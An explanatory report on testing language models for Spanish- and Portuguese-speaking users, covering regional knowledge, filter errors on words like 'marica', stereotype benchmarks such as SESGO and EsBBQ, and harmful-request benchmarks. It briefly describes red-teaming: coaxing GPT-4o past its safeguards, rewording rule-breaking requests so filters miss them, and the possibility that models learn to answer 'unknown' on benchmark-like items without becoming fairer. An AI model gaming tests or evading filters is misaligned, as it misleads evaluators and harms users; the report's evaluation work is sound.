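All nine models with published results did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The gap ranged from 2.2 percentage points for Mistral-large (87.6% against 85.4%) to 10.3 for Qwen2.5-14B (79.1% against 68.8%). Part of the gap may come from the questions, because a larger share of those about Spain concern food and drink. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on Latin America, less than the general-purpose Mistral-medium. The results do not yet include Latam-GPT, a model built to represent the region better.

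All nine models answered the Latin American questions more accurately in Spanish than in English translation. For Brazil, six of them did better in Portuguese than in English.

Accuracy also varied between Latin American countries, but some countries had far more questions than others, with 4,893 for Mexico and 180 for Honduras. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for Mexico and 6 for Honduras, so small differences in rank between countries with few questions may be due to chance.

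These tests measure knowledge, which doesn't establish whether a model is safe. A model may know that *memelas* come from Puebla and still recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. Refusing requests for a weapon doesn't require that regional knowledge either. The scores are more useful for deciding where to test safety first, and Chilean slang would be a good candidate.

### The claim of a digital linguistic bias

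The linguists Muñoz-Basols, Palomares Marín and Moreno-Fernández introduced the term "digital linguistic bias" in *El Sesgo Lingüístico Digital (SLD) en la inteligencia artificial* (2024) to describe both the influence of English on the Spanish that models produce and the preference for some varieties of Spanish over others. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues cite the three linguists' finding that Peninsular Spanish made up half of the Spanish training data behind models from MarIA, a project that drew on Spain's national library. That is far more than Spain's share of native speakers.

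The evidence that models handle Spain's Spanish best is fairly strong, at least for vocabulary. The cause is less certain because developers of the main models do not publish their training data. As a remedy, Muñoz-Basols and colleagues call for coordinated action by institutions, but *Regulation of Spanish in Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Royal Spanish Academy's own AI project for standardising and simplifying the language.

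General benchmarks can easily miss errors in regional vocabulary. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) describes how researchers trained a translation model to produce either Castilian or Latin American Spanish. On FLORES-200, a standard translation test, its score fell slightly, from 54.1 to 53.4 for Castilian and 53.5 for Latin American Spanish. Only about 1% of the test's Spanish sentences contain regional vocabulary, so choosing the right regional word hardly affects the score. The researchers therefore wrote their own short test sentences about phones, juice and parking lots, 97 for Castilian and 89 for Latin American Spanish.

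A system that misunderstands what a user wrote is more dangerous than one that answers an Argentine in neutral Spanish, which may sound foreign but do no harm. *Lost in Variation?* (2025) tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Kawasaki reports that they did worse on regional varieties.

### How a regional word leads to a filter error

In May 2021 a Colombian news outlet's Facebook page shared a video of protesters chanting at President Iván Duque to stop *hacerte el marica* on television. Facebook removed the post because *marica* was on its list of banned slurs, and a second human review upheld the removal. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Facebook's decisions, overturned the removal in its *Colombia protests* decision, noting that Colombians also use the word to mean "dude" or "idiot".

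The Board accepted, however, that casual use of *marica* can still demean gay men, and it restored the post because of the public interest in the protests. An evaluator who labels the word "safe in Colombia" would therefore also be oversimplifying.

People made this decision, but an automatic filter with the same list would repeat it on every message. If the Colombian clinics used such a filter on their chatbot, it could block a patient's message such as *marica, me duele el pecho* ("man, my chest hurts").

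Filters can also make the opposite error and let abuse through. Pérez and colleagues give the example of *trola*, which means "lie" in Spain but "whore" in Rioplatense Spanish. The masculine form, *trolo*, is a slur against gay men. A filter that uses only the Peninsular meaning would miss both insults.

To measure such errors, the researchers tested classifiers on 5,670 replies to tweets from Argentine news outlets, 479 of which contained hate speech. They compared three general language models with BETO, a smaller Spanish model they had trained on tens of thousands of labelled local examples. The figures are averages over four kinds of hate speech: against women, LGBTI people, ethnic groups or immigrants, and the poor.

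| Classifier | Share of its flags that were correct | Share of hate speech it caught |
|---|---|---|
| BETO, trained on local data | 72.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2% | 61.2% |
| Mixtral | 25.1% | 83.8% |
| Aya | 11.9% | 93.0% |

About six in ten of GPT-3.5's flags were wrong, and it missed almost four in ten hateful comments. BETO raised far fewer false alarms but missed 44% of the hateful comments. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to current filters.

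The classifiers generally did as well or better on comments that contained regional words than on those without, possibly because many of the words were slurs and therefore strong clues. But the researchers had told the general models that the tweets came from Argentina and shown them twelve labelled examples. A filter built for worldwide use may not have that information or those examples. All the comments also came from one country, so the experiment can't show whether the classifiers would have done better on comments from Spain.

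*From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists hate speech datasets from several Spanish-speaking countries, including 6,000 labelled tweets from Spain, 9,834 from Chile and 11,000 from Mexico. An evaluator could run one current filter on all of them, but the results would be hard to compare because the Mexican set covers only hostility to LGBT people and the others use different definitions of hate speech. It would be better to have speakers from each country write equivalent messages, some abusive and some harmless, and then count for each country how many harmless messages the filter blocks and how many abusive ones it passes.

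Even local annotators disagree about some messages. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) reports that annotators' votes differed on about 34% of the Mexican videos in its dataset, most often over whether a video was offensive or harmless. The word *wey*, roughly "dude", was frequent in the transcripts of the offensive videos. A classifier trained on these transcripts could learn to treat an ordinary Mexican word as a sign of abuse.

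### Indigenous languages

Quechua, a family of related languages, has about 9 to 10 million speakers, according to *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025). Most work on language models and Indigenous languages concerns translation. AmericasNLP, a research workshop, has organised competitions since 2021 for translation from Spanish into languages such as Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl. *Imperfect Language, Artificial Intelligence, and the Human Mind* (2025) reports that Court and Elsner (2024) found that large language models struggled to translate Southern Quechua into Spanish and did worse than smaller models trained for the task.

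Research on harm has concentrated on social media. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights organisation, included Quechua in a study of content moderation in four languages. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. For *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (2026), Thakur surveyed Quechua users, conducted interviews and analysed comments on TikTok and YouTube, and found that women were more likely to report harassment.

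These studies could help evaluators decide which harms to test for, but they do not measure how a chatbot responds to a dangerous request in Quechua. XSafety, M-ALERT and the AI safety institutes' joint tests do not cover any Indigenous language of the Americas. Anyone writing a Quechua safety test would need to treat the main varieties separately, since Thakur distinguishes Central Quechua, Southern Quechua and the Kichwa of Ecuador. They would also need to record whether the model understood each prompt, because a low harmful-response rate could otherwise be misleading, as Qwen3's was in Yoruba.

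## Tests for stereotypes found in Spain and Latin America

A model that is fluent in Colombian Spanish may still identify the Venezuelan in a story as the thief without evidence. Stereotype tests measure how often models give such answers. Stereotypes differ between countries, so a test written for the United States will include some that few people in Bogotá hold and omit others that are common there.

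### How the English original works

The usual method comes from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Each item describes a scene with two people from different groups and offers three answers to a question about them: one person, the other, or "unknown". Suppose Ana and Luis have just left a maths exam, and the question is who found it hard. Nothing in the scene indicates who did, so "unknown" is correct, and a model that picks Ana may be relying on a stereotype about women.

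A second version adds that Luis left half the paper blank. The correct answer is now "Luis", so the question tests whether the model follows a stereotype despite the evidence. BBQ also asks the reverse question (who found it easy?), because a model that always answers "Ana" may do so regardless of the question. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 58,492 questions covering nine characteristics, such as age, religion and nationality, and two combinations of them.

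The bias score for ambiguous questions, which *PakBBQ* (2025) also uses in its adaptation for Pakistan, is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Accuracy here is the share of questions the model answers with "unknown". Suppose it does so for 70 of 100 questions, and of the other 30 answers, 24 follow the stereotype and 6 go against it. The first factor is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the second is 2 × (24 / 30) − 1 = 0.6, so the score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. This is the same as (24 − 6) / 100.

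A bias score of 0 can mean that the model always answers "unknown", or that it guesses and its errors cancel out, so the score is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

### SESGO and Latin American sayings

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Latin America. The team, based mainly in Bogotá, collected sayings and common expressions from academic literature, books and the media. One example is *el que va con indio va solo* ("whoever goes with an Indian goes alone"), which portrays Indigenous people as disloyal. The researchers then invented situations where such a saying might come up, and wrote an ambiguous and a clarified version of each.

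They tested for prejudice against migrants using posts from El Barómetro, a project that monitors hostile talk about migrants on Latin American social media, and identified 35 recurring claims, including that migrants commit crimes. They took no migration items from BBQ because those mostly concern Asian and Middle Eastern migrants to the United States, while about 6.5 million Venezuelans have settled elsewhere in Latin America.

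| Category | New prompts | Adapted from BBQ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 744 | 574 | 1,318 |
| Gender | 18 | 666 | 684 |
| Xenophobia | 1,344 | 0 | 1,344 |
| Social class | 408 | 402 | 810 |
| All | 2,514 | 1,642 | 4,156 |

The gender items are almost all translations, because the researchers judged that gender stereotypes are similar across Western societies. Some of the racism items are specific to Colombia. They use historically Black Colombian surnames or contrast the Caribbean coast with the central highlands, so a good result on them is weaker evidence about Peru or Mexico than about Colombia.

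Robles and colleagues also replaced BBQ's score with their own:

score = ± √[(1 − accuracy)² + lean²]

The lean is the share of answers that wrongly disadvantage the marginalised group minus the share that wrongly disadvantage the other group. For ambiguous questions, it equals the BBQ score. The sign shows which group the errors disadvantage more, and 0 is a perfect result. Four hypothetical models show how the two scores differ.

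| "Unknown" answers out of 100 | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | BBQ score | SESGO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 24 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 54 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |

The SESGO score detects the bias of the model in the last row, which BBQ's score would make look unbiased. But the SESGO score combines prejudice with inaccuracy, and inaccuracy usually contributes more. In one run, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.694 on the ambiguous questions, with only 32% answered correctly and a lean of 0.139.

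The sign of a score can also mislead. A small DeepSeek model's score went from −0.08 to +0.09 when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Its lean barely changed, from −0.001 to 0.004, but it crossed zero. The paper describes this model as mildly biased against the non-marginalised group, but the lean is too small to support that description.

### English and Spanish compared

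Robles and colleagues tested six models on the original English BBQ items and their Spanish translations, to separate the effect of language from that of content. The results below are for ambiguous questions.

| Model | "Unknown" in English | "Unknown" in Spanish | Lean in English | Lean in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.5% | 97.6% | 0.034 | 0.023 |
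| DeepSeek R1 (7B distilled version) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.9% | 83.3% | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8% | 44.9% | 0.113 | 0.158 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "uncensored" | 71.1% | 52.3% | 0.122 | 0.178 |

Four of the six models did worse in Spanish than in English, although the researchers count three in the paper's text. The gap was large only for the two Llama models, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Spanish. The researchers conclude that methods for reducing bias in English do not transfer effectively to Spanish. Their results support this for the Llama models and, more weakly, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not as a general rule.

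All six models answered the clarified questions more accurately in Spanish, which also complicates the conclusion. Llama 3.1 got 91.1% right in Spanish and 83.4% in English. It may have been more likely to name someone in Spanish, which would raise its accuracy when the scene contains the answer and lower it otherwise.

All six models had worse scores on the full SESGO set than on the translated items. Robles and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of local stereotypes and expressions. However, the full set also adds a new subject, migration, and most of the increase seems to come from there. GPT-4o mini scored 0.514 on ambiguous questions about migrants but no more than 0.069 in any other category, including racism, where more than half the prompts were new. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.285 on migrants and at most 0.037 elsewhere. (The paper's captions for the ambiguous and clarified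 results by category are swapped, as its appendix shows.)

The migrant items are the most useful part of SESGO for a developer, because a translated BBQ would have shown almost no bias in GPT-4o mini and missed the subject on which the model did worst.

### EsBBQ and CaBBQ in Spain

*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) adapts BBQ to Spain, in Spanish and Catalan. The researchers first surveyed the public about negative stereotypes they had heard or suffered from. The 705 responses contained 289 different stereotypes. The researchers kept those that came up at least three times, or twice if at least one respondent had been affected personally.

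They then checked each BBQ template, a scene with blanks for the two groups, against the survey and published sources such as news reports and statistics. The table gives the outcome for five of the nine categories and for all templates.

| BBQ category | Templates | Kept | Kept with different groups | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
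| Nationality | 25 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Race and ethnicity | 30 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Religion | 25 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| All nine categories | 234 | 145 | 68 | 21 |

A translated American test would have worked for nearly all the gender and age items, but for only 15 of the 80 items on nationality, ethnicity and religion.

The team added 110 templates, some of them in a new category for stereotypes about Spain's own regions, such as the idea that Andalusians speak badly. Seventeen residents of Spain checked the new templates, with at least four people reviewing each one. Filling in the blanks produced 27,320 questions in each language.

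The researchers tested nine families of downloadable models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each possible answer, including several ways of saying "unknown", and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than asking it to write an answer.

Every model had a positive average bias score in both languages, meaning it leaned towards stereotypes. The lean was strongest on questions about physical appearance, followed by social class. On religion, the models tended to go against the stereotype. Some small base models often answered "unknown" correctly but did poorly on the clarified questions, where they only had to find the answer in the text. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues warn that such a model's low bias score may reflect weak comprehension, which also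 affected harmful-response rates in Yoruba.

For clarified questions, the bias score is the model's accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype minus its accuracy when they contradict it. A model that is right 95% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second scores 0.07. The models that answered clarified questions most accurately tended to have the highest bias scores. The instruction-trained Salamandra 7B, a model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with an emphasis on Spanish and Catalan, was the most accurate on clarified questions and showed the strongest bias on ambiguous ones.

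The researchers ask whether a model can learn a language and its culture without also learning its prejudices, but their results do not settle the question. The instruction-trained Salamandra models had not yet gone through alignment, the stage at which developers usually train a model to avoid stereotyped answers. Among the instruction-trained models, larger ones were generally more accurate on both kinds of question, and companies' models such as Gemma 3 had a smaller gap between the two. The correlation between accuracy and stereotyping may therefore reflect differences in safety training more than a necessary trade-off.

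EsBBQ and SESGO scores are not comparable because the two tests use different questions, formulas and ways of obtaining answers. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues also say that many of the stereotypes and some of the vocabulary in EsBBQ will not suit countries outside Europe. A bank that serves both Spain and Colombia would have to run both tests.

### Ways of finding local stereotypes

SESGO drew its stereotypes from published material and social media posts, which a small team can do without recruiting hundreds of people. However, this method tends to find stereotypes that someone has already written about. Independent experts did not review the prompts, and Robles and colleagues suggest such a review, along with user studies, as future work.

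In *Scalable and Culturally Specific Stereotype Dataset Construction via Human-LLM Collaboration*, Ma, Guerrerio and Vosoughi (2025) got GPT-4o, despite its safeguards, to list stereotypes common in Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Nicaragua and Spain. For each country, five people born and raised there then rated how common each stereotype was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded any stereotype with a median rating of 2 or less.

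The resulting dataset, EspanStereo, contains 538 stereotypes. Raters confirmed 97% of the candidate stereotypes for Mexico and Spain, 92% for Argentina, 86% for Colombia and 71% for Nicaragua. The Nicaraguan rate was lower mainly because GPT-4o generated many prejudices about immigrants from other Latin American countries that the raters did not recognise. The Nicaraguan raters confirmed only 36% of the candidates about race.

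Any two countries shared at most about a fifth of their stereotypes. One stereotype from Argentina was that women are bad at barbecue. Raters in Spain accepted the stereotype that women are unsuited to science and technology careers, but raters in the other countries for which GPT-4o proposed it did not. This casts some doubt on the assumption behind SESGO that gender items transfer easily. However, each country had five raters, so two or three people could change the outcome. Only 13% of the stereotypes also appear in CrowS-Pairs, a widely used American dataset.

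The raters earned $15 an hour, and checking a model's list of stereotypes takes much less time than compiling one. But a model can only generate stereotypes it has learned. The raters also did not include members of some targeted groups. The Nicaraguan data includes prejudices against Creoles, but no Afro-descendant, Miskito, Garífuna or Rama person took part in that country's checks. Mestizo raters can confirm that a prejudice is common among people like themselves, but may not know of other prejudices the targeted groups encounter.

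For *HESEIA*, Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) ran a free training course on AI and bias for 370 secondary teachers in 2024. Together with 5,370 students from 189 schools, the teachers wrote 45,416 sentences (some descriptions give 46,499). The teachers learned to write sets of sentences that differ only in the group or trait they mention, such as "a teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and the same sentence with "poor". They marked the kind of bias in each sentence, and a friend or relative also looked for bias in the models' outputs.

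Many sentences combine several characteristics, such as being poor and Venezuelan. Others are about a school subject or local life. One dismisses *cuarteto*, the popular dance music of Córdoba, as music for the uneducated, a stereotype that a researcher working from the academic literature would be unlikely to find.

The researchers asked four models whether each sentence expressed a stereotype, and recorded how often the models answered "don't know". When a model recognised a stereotype, the researchers asked separately whether it agreed with the stereotype, and counted "yes" and "don't know" as failures to reject it. For comparison, they asked the same questions about a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs.

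| Model | "Don't know", HESEIA | "Don't know", CrowS-Pairs | Not rejected, HESEIA | Not rejected, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53% | 33% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 22% | 57% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 16% | 97% | 93% |

Ivetta and colleagues conclude that models are less aware of the stereotypes in HESEIA than of those in older datasets. That is plausible, but some HESEIA sentences may not express a stereotype. "Wind power is accessible to the rich" is at least debatable, and in a pair about rich and poor teachers, one sentence may be there only as a contrast. "Don't know" would be a reasonable answer to such sentences. Mistral 7B failed to reject 97% of the stereotypes in HESEIA, but it also failed to reject 93% of those in the Spanish CrowS-Pairs, so we can learn little about HESEIA from its result.

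The course cost $300 per teacher, or about $111,000 for all 370, which is roughly $2.40 per sentence. Most of that money paid for 36 hours of teacher training, and the teachers spent at most two of those hours writing sentences. The 245 teachers who finished the course were more likely by the end to reject claims such as "AI systems have no opinions and cannot discriminate".

The HESEIA dataset mainly represents one part of Argentina because the classes were in person and most participants came from Córdoba and nearby areas. The researchers say they chose depth over breadth and are preparing an online version. Teachers volunteered for the course, so it probably attracted those already interested in the subject. The team kept openly offensive material out of classrooms, which makes the dataset a poor source for the most violent prejudices.

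Some of the same researchers have since tried a faster method with wider coverage. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2026) recruited 83 participants from 15 countries through a two-hour workshop and an online hackathon. Each participant saw a nationality paired with a trait, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could add new pairs for others to rate. The software started with a small set of examples from HESEIA and gave priority to pairs about the participant's own country or nearby ones.

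LACES contains 4,789 associations, about half in Spanish and half in English, but only 1,266 of them received more than one rating. Many are harmless, such as Chile and *piscola*, a drink of pisco and cola. Only 338 concern negative traits, and these were also the most disputed. An evaluator testing for prejudice would need to select associations carefully and collect more ratings.

| Dataset | Source of the stereotypes | Who checked them | Size | Main cost |
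|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESGO | Literature, media, social media and BBQ | The researchers | 4,156 prompts | Research time |
| EsBBQ | BBQ and a public survey in Spain | Survey answers, published sources and 17 residents | 27,320 questions | Research time and professional translation |
| EspanStereo | GPT-4o | Five local people for each set of stereotypes | 538 stereotypes | $15 an hour for raters |
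| HESEIA | Teachers and students | Teachers, with friends and relatives | 45,416 sentences | $300 per teacher |
| LACES | Workshop and hackathon participants | Other participants | 4,789 associations | A workshop and volunteers' time |

These methods are most useful together. A model can quickly propose candidate stereotypes for a new country, and local people can add those it missed. Which associations count as stereotypes also depends on how many annotators must agree. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), an earlier dataset with annotators in Spain, Mexico and many other countries, includes an association even if only one of three annotators calls it a stereotype. EspanStereo's majority rule might have excluded many of these associations.

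### Whose opinions models reflect in Argentina

A model can avoid insulting any group and still present one part of society's views as everyone's. *Algorithmic Biases and Social Representation in Generative Language Models (LLM)*, by the Argentine think tank Fundar, describes an early test of this in Argentina. Fundar put 78 questions from the 2020 Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard, and a model from Cohere, then checked which kinds of Argentine respondents had answered most similarly.

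The answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bard and Cohere's model most resembled those of men and people interested in politics. GPT-3.5 Turbo's and Bard's answers also resembled those of older and more educated respondents, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's resembled those of people on the political right. But GPT-3.5 Turbo left 53 questions unanswered and Cohere's model 50, so their profiles are based on only 25 and 28 answers. Bard left 11 unanswered. Its answers were closer to the right on international relations and to the left on democracy.

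When a question mentioned "our country", Bard and Cohere's model treated it as the United States, and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it did not know which country was meant. All three models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The method is still cheap to repeat because the survey organisation has already done the interviews, which are the expensive part.

### From a test score to harm in real use

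A model with a high SESGO score for xenophobia may or may not reject Venezuelans unfairly when a company in Bogotá uses it to shortlist job applicants. SESGO gives the model a short scene and three answers to choose from, whereas shortlisting requires it to read full CVs, follow the company's instructions and produce a ranking or a summary. The stereotype may not affect that work, or it may affect it in a way that multiple-choice questions would not detect.

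Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues cite several studies in which bias measured inside a model, for example in how it represents words, was only weakly related to its behaviour in practical tasks. BBQ was partly a response to this problem, since answering questions is a practical task. But a model's bias when answering questions could still differ from its bias when screening applicants. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that bias may vary between tasks, and they warn that a low score does not prove a model is less biased. Robles and colleagues accept that fixed answers may oversimplify how bias appears in open conversation.

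Good scores may also mislead because a model could have learned to answer "unknown" whenever a question looks like a BBQ item, without becoming fairer elsewhere. BBQ has been public for years, and Google and Anthropic have both reported results on it. New questions, such as SESGO's items about migrants, reduce this risk until they end up in training data too.

The company could measure the harm more directly by testing the system's actual shortlisting decisions, which no SESGO score measures. It could give the system 1,000 real or realistic applications twice, changing only the applicant's nationality from Colombian to Venezuelan. Suppose the system shortlists 300 of the Colombian versions and 270 of the Venezuelan ones, with 40 applicants losing their place because of the change and 10 gaining one. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 4.4,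 so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers could also repeat this experiment with many models to find out whether those with worse benchmark scores treat applicants less fairly. Six models, the number in SESGO, would be too few, because the rankings by benchmark score and by fairness to applicants would need a correlation of about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Neither Robles and colleagues nor Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues compared their scores with decisions in a real deployment.

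Until someone establishes that link for a particular use, the scores are best used to choose what to investigate. SESGO's results are a good reason to test a Colombian hiring system for bias against Venezuelans before testing it for other biases. They cannot show how many people the system would harm. Finding out whether a model would write abuse about migrants on request requires a different kind of test.

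### Criticism of the scoring, and newer models

Bias scores from multiple-choice tests can be hard to compare between studies. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies calculate these scores in different ways, so a difference between two published results may come from the formula instead of the models. The same 100 answers gave 0.18 under BBQ's formula and 0.35 under SESGO's. If studies published the number of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers, anyone could calculate either score.

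*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) describes a Filipino version of BBQ that averages results over 50 runs. The paper criticises the original BBQ and its adaptations for asking each question only once, because a model may answer differently the next time. This criticism applies less to the Spanish tests. Robles and colleagues ran theirs at five temperatures, and most models' scores hardly changed. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which gives the same result every time but is less like how people use a chatbot.

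Datasets of contrasting sentences have drawn stronger criticism. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues recount that earlier reviewers found such datasets often left the harm unclear or swapped in groups that made no meaningful contrast, and that small changes of wording could alter the results. EspanStereo and HESEIA both use contrasting sentences. The EspanStereo team had people review every example in two rounds. Ivetta and colleagues concede that nobody outside the participating communities has validated HESEIA, and they plan to add outside validation.

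Both teams also defend disagreement between annotators, arguing that it reflects real differences in how people in the same country perceive stereotypes. That is reasonable, but it makes a single score less meaningful. A developer would learn more from separate results for stereotypes that all five raters recognised and those that only three did.

The results from SESGO, EsBBQ, EspanStereo and HESEIA cover only models from early 2025 or before. Ma and colleagues tested only XLM-R and BETO, two older models that do not hold conversations. These results cannot show how a model released in 2026 treats a Venezuelan in Colombia or a Moroccan in Spain. However, the SESGO, EsBBQ and HESEIA datasets are public, and running SESGO's 4,156 short prompts on a new model would take little time or money.

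## Tests for harmful requests, false claims and advice under local law

A model that answers "unknown" to every question about a Venezuelan and a Colombian may still write abuse about Venezuelans when a user asks for it. Testing for this requires realistic requests and a rule for deciding which answers are harmful. Testing how a model handles false claims or gives advice also requires a correct answer to each question, which often depends on the country.

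### Requests for hate speech in Portuguese

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes MiJaBench, a benchmark built at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. Each of its 43,961 prompts is designed to get a model to write hateful text about one of 16 groups. The English part has 25,981 prompts about 13 groups and the Portuguese part has 17,980 about nine, or roughly 2,000 per group in each language.

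The researchers built the English and Portuguese parts from separate collections of hateful statements, because an insult can lose its meaning in translation. For example, a remark about watermelons can be a racist slur in the United States but is not offensive in Portuguese.

They ran the prompts on 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. Three large models then voted on whether each answer was harmful. In a sample of 2,112 answers, the majority vote matched human annotators 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese.

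Brito and colleagues report a defence rate, which is 100% minus the harmful-response rate. It varied by up to 42 percentage points within a single model, depending on the group under attack. The table covers the groups that appear in both languages and shows how many percentage points each group's rate was above or below the average.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
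| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The order is similar in both languages, so a developer who found the weaknesses in English would have a fair idea of where to look in Portuguese. The differences are smaller in Portuguese. The researchers suggest this may be because safety training reflects American debates, but the English and Portuguese parts started from different collections of hateful statements, which could also explain the smaller differences.

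Larger models did not treat groups more equally. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters resisted 2% of attacks, and the one with 32 billion resisted 16%. The larger version resisted 31% of attacks aimed at producing hateful text about Black people, but only 7 to 8% of those about people with mental or physical disabilities. These results come from deliberate attacks on models from 2025 or earlier, and ordinary users would see far less hateful text.

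The researchers also trained a very small Llama model to refuse such requests, leaving all prompts about Native Americans out of the training data. Its defence rate on those prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. This is encouraging for groups that no benchmark covers, such as Venezuelans in Colombia. However, MiJaBench contains no harmless prompts, so the experiment could not show whether the model had learned to recognise hatred or had simply become more likely to refuse anything that mentions a minority.

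### Harmful requests in Spanish

MiJaBench appears to have no Spanish counterpart. Its prompts about Latinos and Mexicans are only in English and cover them only as minorities in the United States. M-ALERT is close in size, with about 15,000 Spanish prompts, but these are translated from an English set and do not test whether a model protects Bolivians in Argentina as well as it protects Moroccans in Spain.

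*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger collection, designed instead for training and testing the filters that screen a chatbot's messages. It has 51,000 items in 13 languages, an average of about 3,900 per language. GPT-5 extracted rules from laws and policy documents on AI, and models then wrote requests that break each rule. The Spanish rules come from the EU AI Act, with Spain as the country, and the Portuguese rules come from a Brazilian bill. The collection does not cover any Spanish-speaking country in Latin America.

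Most existing filters did poorly. On average across all the languages, Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8B) caught 34% of simple requests that broke a rule, and 3% once the requests were reworded as routine professional enquiries. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the simple requests and 72% of the reworded ones, but it had the advantage of being given the relevant rule with each request. Many of the rules cover things like skipping a required check on an AI system, which general filters were never meant to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a filter would miss threats or abuse in Spanish.

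Unlike MiJaBench, BabelSafe pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, so evaluators can also count false alarms. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 27% of the simple, harmless requests.

The best direct measurement of harmful answers in Spanish comes from *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers translated 363 scenarios about illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour into Mexican Spanish, and the researchers gave each scenario to four models, once as text and once with an image. Nine native speakers of each language scored every answer in that language on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of ratings that were "mildly harmful" or worse.

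| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

These four models were, on average, slightly safer in Spanish than in English, but their ranking also changed, which matters more to someone choosing a model. Pixtral Large was clearly the worst in English, while Qwen Omni was the worst in Spanish, so a Mexican company that relied on the English results would have avoided Pixtral Large instead of Qwen Omni.

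Different people scored the responses in each language, and a more lenient Mexican panel could account for part of the difference. Ford and colleagues reply that leniency would have lowered every model's rate, but Qwen Omni's rose. Their argument supports the change in the models' ranking more strongly than the size of the drop for GPT-5 or Pixtral Large.

Their explanation of the result is less convincing. They argue that safety training teaches models to recognise manipulative wording in English but not in Spanish. If so, the same manipulation should work better in Spanish, but it worked worse. A simpler possible explanation is that some prompts lost their force in translation. They consider this insufficient, noting that prompts built around a harmful image worked relatively better in Spanish, which a general loss of force would not explain.

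The translators did not adapt the scenarios to Mexico, so the results show how the models handle a US list of harms in Mexican Spanish. They cannot show whether the models would help with a fraud that depends on how Mexican banks or public services work.

### What a regional test can contain

Arabic is a useful model for Spanish because it is also used in many countries, with one formal standard and many spoken varieties. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 801 prompts that people wrote in Arabic, each with an ideal answer. Its eight categories include weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. The largest category, with about a quarter of the prompts, covers Islamic and Arab culture.

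Human annotators scored the answers of seven models on a four-point scale from "safe" to "extremely unsafe". Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 68% safe answers, followed by the Saudi model ALLaM with 58% and GPT-4o with 54%. The testers had looked for the prompts that were best at eliciting unsafe answers, so these figures are a poor guide to how safe the models are in ordinary conversations.

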